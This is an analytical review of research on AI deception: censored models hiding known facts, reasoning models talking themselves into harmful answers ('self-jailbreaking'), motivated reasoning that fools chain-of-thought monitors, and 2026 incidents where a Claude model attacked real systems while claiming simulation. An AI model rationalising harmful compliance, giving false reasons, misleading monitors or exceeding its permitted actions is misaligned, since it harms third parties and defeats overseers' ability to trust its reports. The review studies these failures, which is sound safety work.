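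The team examined 300 responses, balanced between refusals and other answers. The model had skipped its reasoning in 96 per cent of the refusals. But only 60 per cent of the responses with skipped reasoning were refusals, which implies that the model also skipped its reasoning in about 64 per cent of the other answers. Some of these were harmless answers of three sentences or fewer, and others were longer and followed the Communist Party's position.

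An empty chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of censorship on its own. Rager and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised the official answers, which would explain why it can write them without reasoning. But the model could equally skip its reasoning because a question is easy.

They also tested whether skipping the reasoning causes refusals. They made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused three, including one about types of tea and their origins. Skipping the reasoning seems to cause few refusals by itself, at least on harmless questions, so whatever leads the model to refuse a political question probably also leads it to skip the reasoning.

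Rager and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a second measurement that skipping the reasoning makes refusal more likely. They compared the scores the model gave to "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer, and the difference was 3.43 times as large when the model skipped its reasoning. This supports their conclusion only if "Sorry" already had the higher score after full reasoning. If "Okay" did, which would be less surprising for a harmless question, a larger difference would make an apology less likely.

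Qiu and colleagues saw nothing like this in the full DeepSeek-R1. Every response except the 12 Type 1 cases had a chain of thought that mentioned the topic. The two studies used different models and different requests, and either difference could explain the contrast.

### True and false answers from the same model

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of suppressed knowledge. The researchers checked answers from two open Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, fact by fact. Both models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the results do not depend on a company's external filters.

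OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tibet, Hong Kong and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The team kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test. They then collected over 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these topics freely, and had a Google model verify them.

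Each Qwen model answered every question ten times. The Google model recorded whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

| Average over single answers | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
| Answers contradicting at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |

The team chose questions that Qwen3-32B did badly on, so these figures do not show how often the models give false answers about Chinese politics in general. The selection also favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it refused to answer, because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer scored close to 0. GPT-4.1 mini had an advantage because the facts came from its own answers.

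Asking the models the same questions repeatedly shows which facts they can state. For 68.8 per cent of the facts, Qwen3-32B gave more correct statements than contradictions over ten attempts. Asked how government policy had affected Uyghur traditions, it usually praised the government for protecting them, but it occasionally described the restrictions. Another test question was why the police detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008. He had helped to write Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, and a model that had never learned this could hardly guess it.

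For Qwen3-VL-8B, the corresponding figure was only 26.5 per cent, and nearly 30 per cent of the facts never came up. The model may not have known those facts. However, most of the methods the team tried for making the two models answer more honestly drew out more of the facts without supplying any, although none eliminated the false answers.

The results establish fairly well that these models have knowledge they often leave out or contradict. Casademunt and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches the models to censor. Conflicting sources in the training data may also contribute. Chinese state media and foreign newspapers give opposite accounts of Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, and a model trained on both could produce either account without any later training to suppress the other. It would still have the knowledge, but its false answers would come partly from imitating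 its sources.

Much larger models have the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B contradicted at least one fact in 38 to 44 per cent of their answers to the same questions.

### Whether the models can identify their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues next tested whether the two Qwen3 models could tell which of their answers were untruthful. They counted an answer as truthful if it mentioned more than half the facts, contradicted none and scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty. They counted it as untruthful if it mentioned no more than half the facts and scored 50 or below. They left out answers on which these measures disagreed, which made the task easier.

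They asked the model about its own answers in two ways. In one, they showed it an answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, they continued the original conversation and asked whether the model had made any inaccurate or biased statements. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method flagged as untruthful. A perfect method would flag 100 per cent of the untruthful answers and none of the truthful ones.

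| Method | Qwen3-32B: untruthful | Qwen3-32B: truthful | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 89.8 | 6.1 | 99.1 | 6.5 |
| The model judges it as another model's answer | 80.9 | 8.3 | 95.5 | 29.0 |
| The model judges it as its own answer | 77.6 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 51.6 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 85.7 | 43.0 | 68.7 | 3.2 |

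Qwen3-32B identified four-fifths of its own untruthful answers when they appeared to come from another model, and accepted more than 90 per cent of the truthful ones. It cannot have relied on the topic alone, because the truthful answers covered the same range of censored subjects. But it may have relied partly on style, because the question also asked about bias and evasion. A model could therefore flag an answer for sounding like a government statement, without checking the facts.

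Qwen3-32B still missed 19 per cent of its own untruthful answers. GPT-4.1 mini missed 10 per cent of the same answers, so roughly half of Qwen3-32B's misses might be hard for any model of this kind to catch. Qwen3-VL-8B missed less than 5 per cent of its own untruthful answers but wrongly flagged 29 per cent of its truthful ones. The 29 per cent figure is imprecise (standard error 9 points) because the model gave few truthful answers.

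Qwen3-VL-8B did much worse when asked about its own answers. It admitted a fault after 20.5 per cent of its untruthful answers and 51.6 per cent of its truthful ones, so it was more likely to admit a fault when it had answered truthfully. It could evidently detect many falsehoods that it did not acknowledge in conversation. The two questions were also worded differently, so the result does not prove that it did worse because the answers were its own. Still, a model's account of its own honesty can be much less reliable than its judgement of the same text in another setting.

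These are tests of reportable awareness, so they leave open whether the model registered the falsehood while writing it.

### Probes trained on other subjects

A probe could in principle detect falsehood without questioning the model. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to China. In the pair they print, the model states in both examples that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but the user asks for accurate information in one and false information in the other.

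The team scored each probe by averaging its accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe on Qwen3-32B scored 71.3 per cent and the one on Qwen3-VL-8B scored 82.7 per cent. When the models judged their own answers as if another model had written them, they scored 86.3 and 83.2 per cent. Running a probe takes less compute than having the model write a verdict. The probe on Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 43 per cent of truthful answers, whereas the one on Qwen3-VL-8B missed 31 per cent of untruthful ones.

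Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions with true and false answers, make this less certain. The same probes had AUCs of only 61 and 53 per cent there, where guessing gives 50, and a probe that detected truth directly should have done better. Since the two statements in the blue whale example are identical, the probe may have learned to detect an instruction to mislead. It may respond to something similar in the censored answers, such as their official tone.

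The probes were not entirely independent of the censored topics either, because the team used the ten questions they had set aside, along with other data, to choose which layer to read and which pair of instructions to train on.

### How much missing training data could explain

Decades of internet censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese text that models are trained on. Some false answers could therefore result from gaps in that text, and Pan and Xu tried to find out how many. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models released between 2023 and 2025, and repeated most of the questions in 100 separate conversations.

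When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. These counts include claims of ignorance, such as "I do not know", as well as open refusals. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with between 6 and 10 per cent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8 per cent.

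If gaps in Chinese training text caused the refusals, the Chinese models should refuse less often in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data cannot fully explain why the Chinese models refuse more. But a developer could also have filtered its English training text, and the 2023 rules require companies to ensure that their training data is lawful.

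Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between the two groups of models narrowed. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models simply refuse more, or are less capable in general. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they lack the training data, because Pan and Xu chose these questions partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. Chinese training text is least likely to have gaps on those subjects.

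ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu think this suggests that regulation played a role, but note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less. They say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Missing training data may explain some of these models' errors, but it cannot explain why Qwen3-32B states a fact in one answer and contradicts it in the next. Repeatedly questioning one model therefore gives better evidence of suppressed knowledge than comparing models from different countries.

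### The reasons that accompany the answers

In the examples that Pan and Xu print, censored models that give a reason for declining seldom say that a rule forbids the subject. ChatGLM apologised and said that as an AI assistant it could "only provide objective information". Another Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as one, then asked for more context.

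That reply about Wei may be literally true, since it refers only to official information, but it misleads the reader. Other answers do not admit to withholding anything, so they give no reason for it. One model described the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

If a model says it lacks information that it reliably gives at other times, a lack of information did not cause the omission. Other stated reasons, such as objectivity, are harder to assess, and none of these studies tested them. ChatGLM might have learned to repeat its sentence about objectivity on sensitive topics, or it might treat some questions as requests for opinion and decline them on any topic.

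A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking for the date, location and death toll of protests in China and several other countries, then asking for opinions about the same protests. If the model gave the facts for every country but declined to give opinions about any, its stated reason of objectivity would fit its behaviour. If it cited objectivity when declining to give even the date of a Chinese protest, but offered opinions about protests in France, that reason would be an after-the-fact justification.

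## Reasoning that ends in answering a request recognised as harmful

A reasoning model may write in its chain of thought that a request is illegal or dangerous, then assume that the user has a good purpose and supply the information. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) gave this pattern its name, which applies only when the user has not tried to manipulate the model.

In one example, a user asked a model for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. In its reasoning, the model described the request as a problem, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request mentioned no security work. The model went on to answer the request.

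### Harmful answers before and after reasoning training

Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained each one from an existing base model to reason about harmless subjects such as mathematics, science or programming. Yong and Bach sent the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark to each reasoning model and its base model. GPT-5 scored every final answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and any score above 1 counted as harmful.

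The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the base models.

The threshold was low, since a score of 2 includes answers that are mostly unhelpful but contain one useful detail. Many of the answers were probably more harmful than that. In a smaller set of self-jailbreaking examples from one model, s1.1-7B, about 90 per cent scored 3, which means an accurate outline with some specifics. The team limited each chain of thought to 500 tokens, which may have cut some models off before they reconsidered.

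GPT-5 also identified the self-jailbreaking sentences in the chains of thought. To check its labels, Yong and Bach reviewed 250 chains by hand, containing nearly 8,300 sentences. When GPT-5 labelled a chain as containing self-jailbreaking, it was right 93.9 per cent of the time, and it found 93.0 per cent of the chains that contained any. It was slightly less accurate at identifying the exact sentences.

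Depending on the model, 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. The rest did not, so reasoning training must also have made the models more willing to answer without any excuse.

Yong and Bach sorted 100 examples of this reasoning, from five models, by type of excuse. The most common excuses included assuming that the user meant well, treating the request as hypothetical, and pointing to some good that an answer could do. Other excuses were that the information was for teaching or fiction, or that a legal exception might apply.

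The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. The team searched these examples for phrases common in self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The models therefore did not copy the phrases from their reasoning examples, though they could have learned them earlier from ordinary text.

### What the excuses do to the activations

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in ordinary chat models. Yong and Bach later looked for something similar in s1.1-7B, using one direction for perceived harmfulness and another for compliance, the tendency to do what the user asks.

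They computed both directions from Qwen2.5 7B, the base model of s1.1-7B, because Qwen responded better to contrasting instructions. For the harmfulness direction, they told Qwen to classify every request as harmful, then as harmless, and took the difference between the average activations. For the compliance direction, they did the same with instructions always to help and always to decline. They then measured how far each sentence in a chain of thought from s1.1-7B moved the activations along the two directions.

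In the most closely analysed example, the user asked how to make a website that promotes racial hatred. A few sentences into its reasoning, the model wrote that this is illegal in many places. In the next sentence it proposed a mock website for educational purposes, and later it suggested that the user might be curious, writing a story or studying extremism. As these excuses accumulated, the harmfulness signal fell and the compliance signal rose. In its final answer, the model wrote that the website was illegal and unethical, then gave steps for making a "mock" one.

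A single conversation could be misleading, so the team ran a controlled comparison on 102 hand-labelled examples. They went back to the point just before a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model write new sentences until GPT-5 classed one as not self-jailbreaking. They kept the request and all the earlier reasoning the same.

| Sentence | Average change in compliance | Average change in perceived harmfulness |
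|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six types of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. On an arbitrary scale, assuming good intent lowered perceived harmfulness the most, by 4.1, and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it the least, by 1.9.

This is fairly strong evidence that the excuses change something inside the model, because nothing else differed before the sentence. It is less clear what they change, because the harmfulness direction came from telling a model which verdict to give, so it may partly track the verdict the model is about to state.

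The direction is also an unreliable measure of how harmful the model considers a request at any one moment. The StrongREJECT prompts scored as safe when Yong and Bach computed the direction from activations during Qwen's replies, but as unsafe when they computed it from activations during the prompts. In the website example, the excuses lowered the score with both versions, so changes in the score seem more reliable than its absolute value.

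### Whether the excuse changes the answer

A justification is enabling if nothing in the request supports it and it changes the model's answer. The assumption that the user is a security professional clearly meets the first condition. The evidence that it changes the answer is less direct, because Yong and Bach report how the regenerated sentences affected the model's activations but not how often the model then refused.

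Their steering experiment fills part of the gap. They added the harmfulness direction to the activations just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the model refused more often as they increased the steering strength. In the website example, steering also changed what the model assumed about the user. The model wrote that the request came from someone who might be planning something illegal, and then refused.

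So the fall in perceived harmfulness probably contributes to the harmful answer. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness direction can make a model refuse even when it has written no excuse, so the experiment does not prove that the excuse was decisive. Yong and Bach also report that self-jailbreaking sentences can make other models more likely to comply.

Other results suggest that the excuse sometimes has little effect on whether a model complies. The compliance signal in s1.1-7B was already high at the end of the user's request, before the model had written any reasoning, whereas in Qwen it was strongly negative. If a model answers many harmful requests without an excuse, it might also have answered some of the others without one. The excuse would then be an after-the-fact justification, even though it came before the answer.

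The team's attempt to prevent self-jailbreaking supports the same conclusion. They retrained Qwen from the start on the 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 from STAR-1, a dataset in which a model recalls a safety policy and works out whether a request breaks it. The rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2 to 4.9 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on science and mathematics questions. The same method reduced the rate in a Llama model from 81.7 to 8.1 per cent. The published safety scores count only harmful answers, so they do not show whether the retrained models also began to refuse harmless requests.

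About 37 per cent of the retrained Qwen model's safe responses still followed a chain of thought that contained self-jailbreaking. Self-jailbreaking therefore does not lead to a harmful answer unless the model is also inclined to comply, and this model's compliance signal had fallen after retraining.

Some of that 37 per cent may be ordinary deliberation, however. In the example that Yong and Bach print, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The model considers whether it could discuss such viruses historically, as a careful model should, then notes that the user wants instructions, and refuses.

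On balance, "enabling justification" seems to describe many of these excuses, but nobody yet knows how many. Yong and Bach already have most of what they need for a direct test. They would still have to let the model finish after each regenerated sentence, prevent it from writing a new excuse, and count the harmful answers.

### Whether the models recognised the harm

Yong and Bach say the models remain aware of the harm. In more than 85 per cent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models wrote this without being asked, while working on the request, so it is better evidence of awareness than their replies to a later question.

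But the 85 per cent depends on how the team selected the cases. The team told GPT-5 that self-jailbreaking happens when a model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and rationalises answering it anyway, so GPT-5 was already looking for chains of thought that showed recognition of the harm. The figure also leaves out harmful answers that came with no excuse. If the 85 per cent held for every model, about 17 to 51 per cent of all the harmful answers would have followed both a statement that the request was harmful and an excuse for answering it.

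The team's other evidence is a classification test. They gave the models each StrongREJECT prompt again and asked whether it was safe or unsafe. The models were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time, but all of these prompts were harmful, so a model that answered "unsafe" to every request would have scored 100 per cent. The invented figures below show what including harmless requests would add to the test.

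| Model | Harmful requests called unsafe | Harmless requests called unsafe | Accuracy on harmful requests alone | Accuracy on an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually tells them apart | 97% | 5% | 97% | 96% |
| Always says "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The wording of the question may also have encouraged the answer "unsafe", because it defined unsafe requests to include any that could cause harm. I doubt that the reasoning models call everything unsafe. Wang and colleagues did include harmless requests when they asked three ordinary chat models a similar question, and those models classified both harmful and harmless requests well. But reasoning training changed the models' refusals drastically, so it could have changed their classifications too. Yong and Bach could have tested this on the safe questions in XSTest, which they had already used to compute their directions.

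Even a good result on a balanced test would establish only that a model is aware of the harm in the sense that it can report it. The sentence-by-sentence measurements also suggest that a model that registers the harm at the start of its reasoning may register it less strongly by the time it answers, so it would be misleading to say simply that the model knew the request was harmful and answered anyway.

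Mao, Zhang and colleagues independently found a broader version of the pattern and gave it nearly the same name in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025). In their main analysis, nearly 80 per cent of unsafe answers followed reasoning that had identified a risk. The figure was 93.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

In 57 to 59 per cent of cases where the five models recognised a request as harmful but still gave a harmful answer, the model decided that it could answer as long as it added a warning. That decision misjudges what a warning achieves, but it need not involve any false assumption about the user. In 37 to 41 per cent of cases, the model invented a good purpose for the request. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, which includes many attempts at manipulation, so some of these purposes may have come from the prompts rather than the models.

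### When assuming good faith is reasonable

A model has to assume something about the user, because most people do not explain why they are asking. If it required proof of good intent, it would refuse many ordinary questions.

An assumption can be reasonable even if nothing in the request directly supports it, as long as it fits most of the people who would send that request. For example, someone who asks how to get into a locked car has probably left the keys inside, and a model can assume this without making up a claim that the user is a locksmith.

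The wording of a request is also evidence about who sent it. Suppose that 10,000 people want to know how thieves steal card details in shops, and that 100 of them are thieves. If half of the thieves but only one in a thousand of the others would ask outright for a plan to steal the details, the model would receive that request from 50 thieves and about 10 other people. About five in six of the people making the request would be thieves, even though thieves are only one in a hundred of those interested in the subject.

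In Yong and Bach's experiments, the user was a researcher, so a model that guessed "this is for research purposes" was in a sense correct. But nothing in the request supported the guess, and the model would give the same answer to anyone else who sent the same request.

Even if a model's assumption about the user is true, it may not justify the answer. A novelist writing about a theft needs a convincing scene, which doesn't require a workable plan. A shop's security manager needs to know where the weak points are and how to fix them. A model interpreting the request in good faith would fit the answer to the purpose it had assumed, or ask the user what the information was for. If a model instead assumes that it is helping a security manager and writes a plan that a thief could use unchanged, the assumption has permitted the answer without otherwise affecting it. This is a useful sign of rationalisation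 because an observer can check for it from the text alone.

### Models rewarded for one thing and told to do another

In Yong and Bach's study, nobody had trained the models to answer harmful requests. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately trained a tendency into a model and then told it to act against that tendency. So they knew what was influencing the answers, as in the experiments with planted hints.

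One study used Llama 3 8B and five training tasks. One task rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. The other four involved no hazardous information and rewarded it for recommending a safe option, a risky option, an immediate benefit or a delayed one. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. After training, the study tested it on new questions and gave it a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

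As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less and less and increasingly claimed that it supported their actions. One model, trained to choose safe options, had to choose between a garden that might contain treasure and a bamboo grove with guaranteed but modest rewards. Under the constitution, it was supposed to seek the highest possible payoff whatever the risk. The model chose the grove, reasoning that a guaranteed reward was the highest one.

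The HarmBench model justified harmful answers in a similar way. After one round of training, it described a request about obtaining illegal drugs as harmful and planned to discuss the dangers of drug use. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request did not explicitly promote hate or harm towards anyone and so did not directly violate the principle of harmlessness. This justification left out the principle's ban on dangerous and illegal content.

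In the four tasks without harmful requests, though, the test prompt was nearly an instruction to rationalise. It told the model to say which option it preferred, explain how each principle supported that choice, and resolve any apparent conflict by explaining how the choice "actually fulfills" the principles. Howe and Carroll also tried stricter prompts that didn't ask for a preference. With these, the models followed the constitution more often, but in most settings they still followed it less as training went on. The HarmBench prompt told the model to check the request against each principle before planning an answer, so this objection applies less to the result for harmful requests.

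These justifications look more like after-the-fact ones than those Yong and Bach reported, because training had already made the answers likely, and models trained towards opposite choices each cited principles that opposed their choice as support for it. But Howe and Carroll did not test whether removing the justifications would change the answers, so some justifications may still have been necessary for reaching those answers.

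### Which monitors noticed

Howe and Carroll used another model as a monitor to judge whether the reasoning was genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to score most of the HarmBench responses because of their content, even after the team explained that the purpose was safety research. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, agreed to score them. It received the constitution, the user's request and the model's reasoning, and scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated).

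As Howe and Carroll expected, the monitor's scores rose over training. They rose partly because the monitor's instructions listed ignoring the constitution as a sign that reasoning was not genuine. A model that disobeyed the constitution would therefore tend to get a worse score whether or not it had rationalised.

The monitor's accuracy depended heavily on its prompt. With an earlier prompt, it missed 20 per cent of the motivated reasoning, and the team relied on the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the rest. With the final prompt, it seems to have raised false alarms. Early in one model's training, the monitor rated only 45 per cent of the reasoning as mostly genuine or better, although the model followed the constitution in nearly 60 per cent of its answers.

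In a separate test, the team asked the monitor whether the model's choice was correct under the constitution. In a small share of cases, the model's reasoning led the monitor to accept a wrong choice. For example, one constitution required the model to prefer lasting benefits over temporary ones, but the model recommended taking a good sword now over a legendary one in a year, because the user might not need a sword by then. The monitor accepted this as a reasonable interpretation. When it saw answers of this kind without the reasoning, it correctly marked them as wrong.

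A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer can therefore do worse than one that reads only the answer. Howe and Carroll observed this failure with a small monitor and give no exact rate for it. They worry it could become more common as the monitored models improve.

### Claims of simulation in 2026

Something similar happened with a leading model in 2026, although it involved actions rather than the disclosure of information. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5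 the evidence from that incident one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real at only about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged this possibility 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent, but acted much as before. It abandoned the original route for the upload only when it was told outright that the target was on the public internet. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 per cent when it could not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, had already named motivated reasoning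 as one of two alignment issues behind the incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute examined another Mythos 5 incident, in which the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even after the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that its actions could cause harm. In those runs, a belief that everything was simulated is very unlikely to have made the attack seem acceptable. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

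Researchers could adapt Anthropic's comparison to the disclosure of information by showing a harmful request to fresh copies of a model and asking how likely the sender is to work in security. If the copies put the chance at 5 per cent, but the model assumes the sender works in security whenever it is about to answer, that assumption does not come from an even-handed reading of the request.

The researchers could then add a sentence to the request that rules out the assumption. A model that depended on the assumption should refuse. If it answered without any excuse, the assumption was probably an after-the-fact justification. If it found a new excuse and then answered, it might need some excuse to answer, but not any particular one.

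## Whether any of this shows an intent to mislead

A model that invents a security professional to excuse a harmful answer, or claims not to know a fact it can state, looks a lot like a person telling a lie. The case for saying that such a model intends to mislead has four premises:

1. The model represents the content as dangerous.
2. That representation affects its answer.
3. The reason it gives is not the one that produced the answer.
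4. The best explanation of the mismatch is that the model aims to mislead the reader.

Here, "aims to mislead" means that the model gives the false reason because of what the reader will come to believe. This does not require the model to be conscious. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a similar definition and adds that the objective behind the deceit may come from the system itself or from outside it.

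If the danger affected the answer and the model cites the danger, its stated reason is at least partly true. The argument for an intent to mislead therefore works only when the model gives another reason, such as ignorance, or assumes a good purpose and answers anyway. Even then the argument is incomplete, because lying requires access to the true reason, and a model could represent a request as dangerous without representing what caused its own answer.

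### Representation, influence and false reasons

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent things. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which other researchers trained only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Researchers can then edit the activations for a square and check whether the model's moves change to suit the altered board. A state that passes both tests carries information about the board and helps to produce the move.

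Zhao and colleagues have evidence from both probes and steering that models represent harmfulness. But "dangerous", unlike the colour of a square, is a label people attach to requests, and a probe may be detecting the topic or tone that comes with it. The steering results are the best evidence against this, because wording alone would not easily explain them. It seems fair to accept that models recognise danger in clear cases, but it remains open how much of what they represent is danger and how much is topic.

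For the argument, it is enough that this representation is a partial cause of the answer, since someone who declines an invitation partly out of shyness can still hide the shyness. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals also depend heavily on other things. This is the main objection to the claim that the representation affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out a partial effect.

It is harder to show that the reason given in a particular refusal is false. Claims of ignorance are the easiest to check because the supposedly unknown facts may appear in other answers, as they did with the censored models.

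Even then, one false answer may be an accident of sampling. A model scores the possible next words, and software usually picks among them partly at random. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The sampling software could have picked the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher. Asking the same question many times guards against this.

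### Why the argument depends on the aim

The first three premises could all be true of someone who is not lying. A person might sense that a subject is dangerous, avoid it for that reason, and later sincerely give a different reason, since people often misreport their own motives. Only an aim to mislead would make this person a liar, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that the model has such an aim, which also has the least direct evidence.

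Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with a program that flips two coins. One decides whether it prints that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it prints that it will or won't admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program prints that it will trade and won't admit it. This output reads like a plan to deceive, but the result of the second flip doesn't depend on the first, or on what anyone believes.

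A model may also give a false explanation without hiding a true one. Shkolnikov told the two models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. The text before that question was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and cannot have made a different choice in each run. When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent probability.

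The models' explanations followed the same pattern. Once a choice was in the conversation, the models explained it, but if the prompt had supplied a reason beforehand, they gave that reason. A model might likewise compose its reason for refusing only when asked. The cases differ because a refusal has an earlier cause in the activations, whereas the secret number did not exist. But when the model later explains its refusal, it may be neither reporting that cause nor trying to hide it.

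### Five rival explanations

At least five explanations besides an intent to mislead could account for a model giving a false reason. An experiment could compare what we would expect under each explanation with what we would expect if the model intended to mislead.

| Explanation | Prediction about the false reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human excuses | It is the excuse people usually give, even if it makes no sense for a model | Set up a case in which the usual excuse would not fool the reader but an unusual one would |
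| Formulas learned in training | The same words follow many different requests, whoever is asking | Train copies on different stock sentences and see whether the reason changes while the model withholds the same facts |
| Consistency with an answer already begun | It fits whatever opening is in the text, even one the model did not write | Insert a refusal at the start of a reply to a harmless question, then ask for the reason |
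| Reward for pleasing a judge | It is the kind of reason that raters scored highly, true or false | Find true and false reasons that judges rate equally and see whether the model still prefers the false one |
| Playing a character | It depends on the role that the prompt sets up | Change the role and keep the reader, the question and the stakes the same |

The sharp rise in refusals citing ethics between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 is some evidence for learned formulas, because it is hard to explain as a change in what would fool the reader. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies probably contributes too. If a model defends an inserted refusal as fluently as one of its own, it can give a false reason without intending to mislead, although it might still intend to in other cases.

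An aim to mislead is hardest to distinguish from the effect of rewarding a model for pleasing a judge, because a false reason that pleases a judge often does so by misleading the judge. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's shifting answers might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the shifts would then be evidence of lying. But training can favour pleasing reasons without the model representing anyone's reaction, just as some moths came to look like bark because birds ate the ones that didn't, without the moths representing what birds believe. The test with equally rated reasons helps only if the ratings were also equal during training, which outsiders can rarely check.

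### Whether the reason changes with the listener

A false reason meant to mislead should depend on what the listener already knows, since a lie they can see through won't mislead them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a test of this. A chat model plays a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model should deceive A only about the age and B only about the mileage.

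They distinguish deception from other falsehoods by how the answers vary. If a model is making something up, its answer will vary widely when a researcher regenerates it. If it has learned a false fact, it will repeat the same answer. A deceptive answer may also be stable within one conversation, but it should change depending on what the listener knows.

Shkolnikov ran a test like this with a fictional trading system, Alpha, that had bought shares after an inside tip. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked Alpha whether it had received non-public information. In one condition Amy already knew about the tip, and in the other she knew only what was in Alpha's report. Concealing the tip brought no financial gain in either condition. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities each model gave to the concealing answer and the honest one.

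| Increase in preference for concealment when Amy did not know | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" was the honest answer | 59 points | 25 points |
| "No" was the honest answer | 8 points | 1 point |

Both models responded differently depending on what the listener knew, which counts against the idea that they give a stock response regardless of who is asking. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased, and a follow-up on the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

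The informed condition also nearly stated the answer, because its prompt included the fact that Amy "knows the merger was communicated to you before it was public." A model that tends to repeat its prompt would admit the tip more often after reading this, even if it took no account of Amy. That could also explain why the effect was so much larger when the honest answer was "yes". A better comparison would include the same fact in both conditions and vary only whether Amy or a manager in another office knows it.

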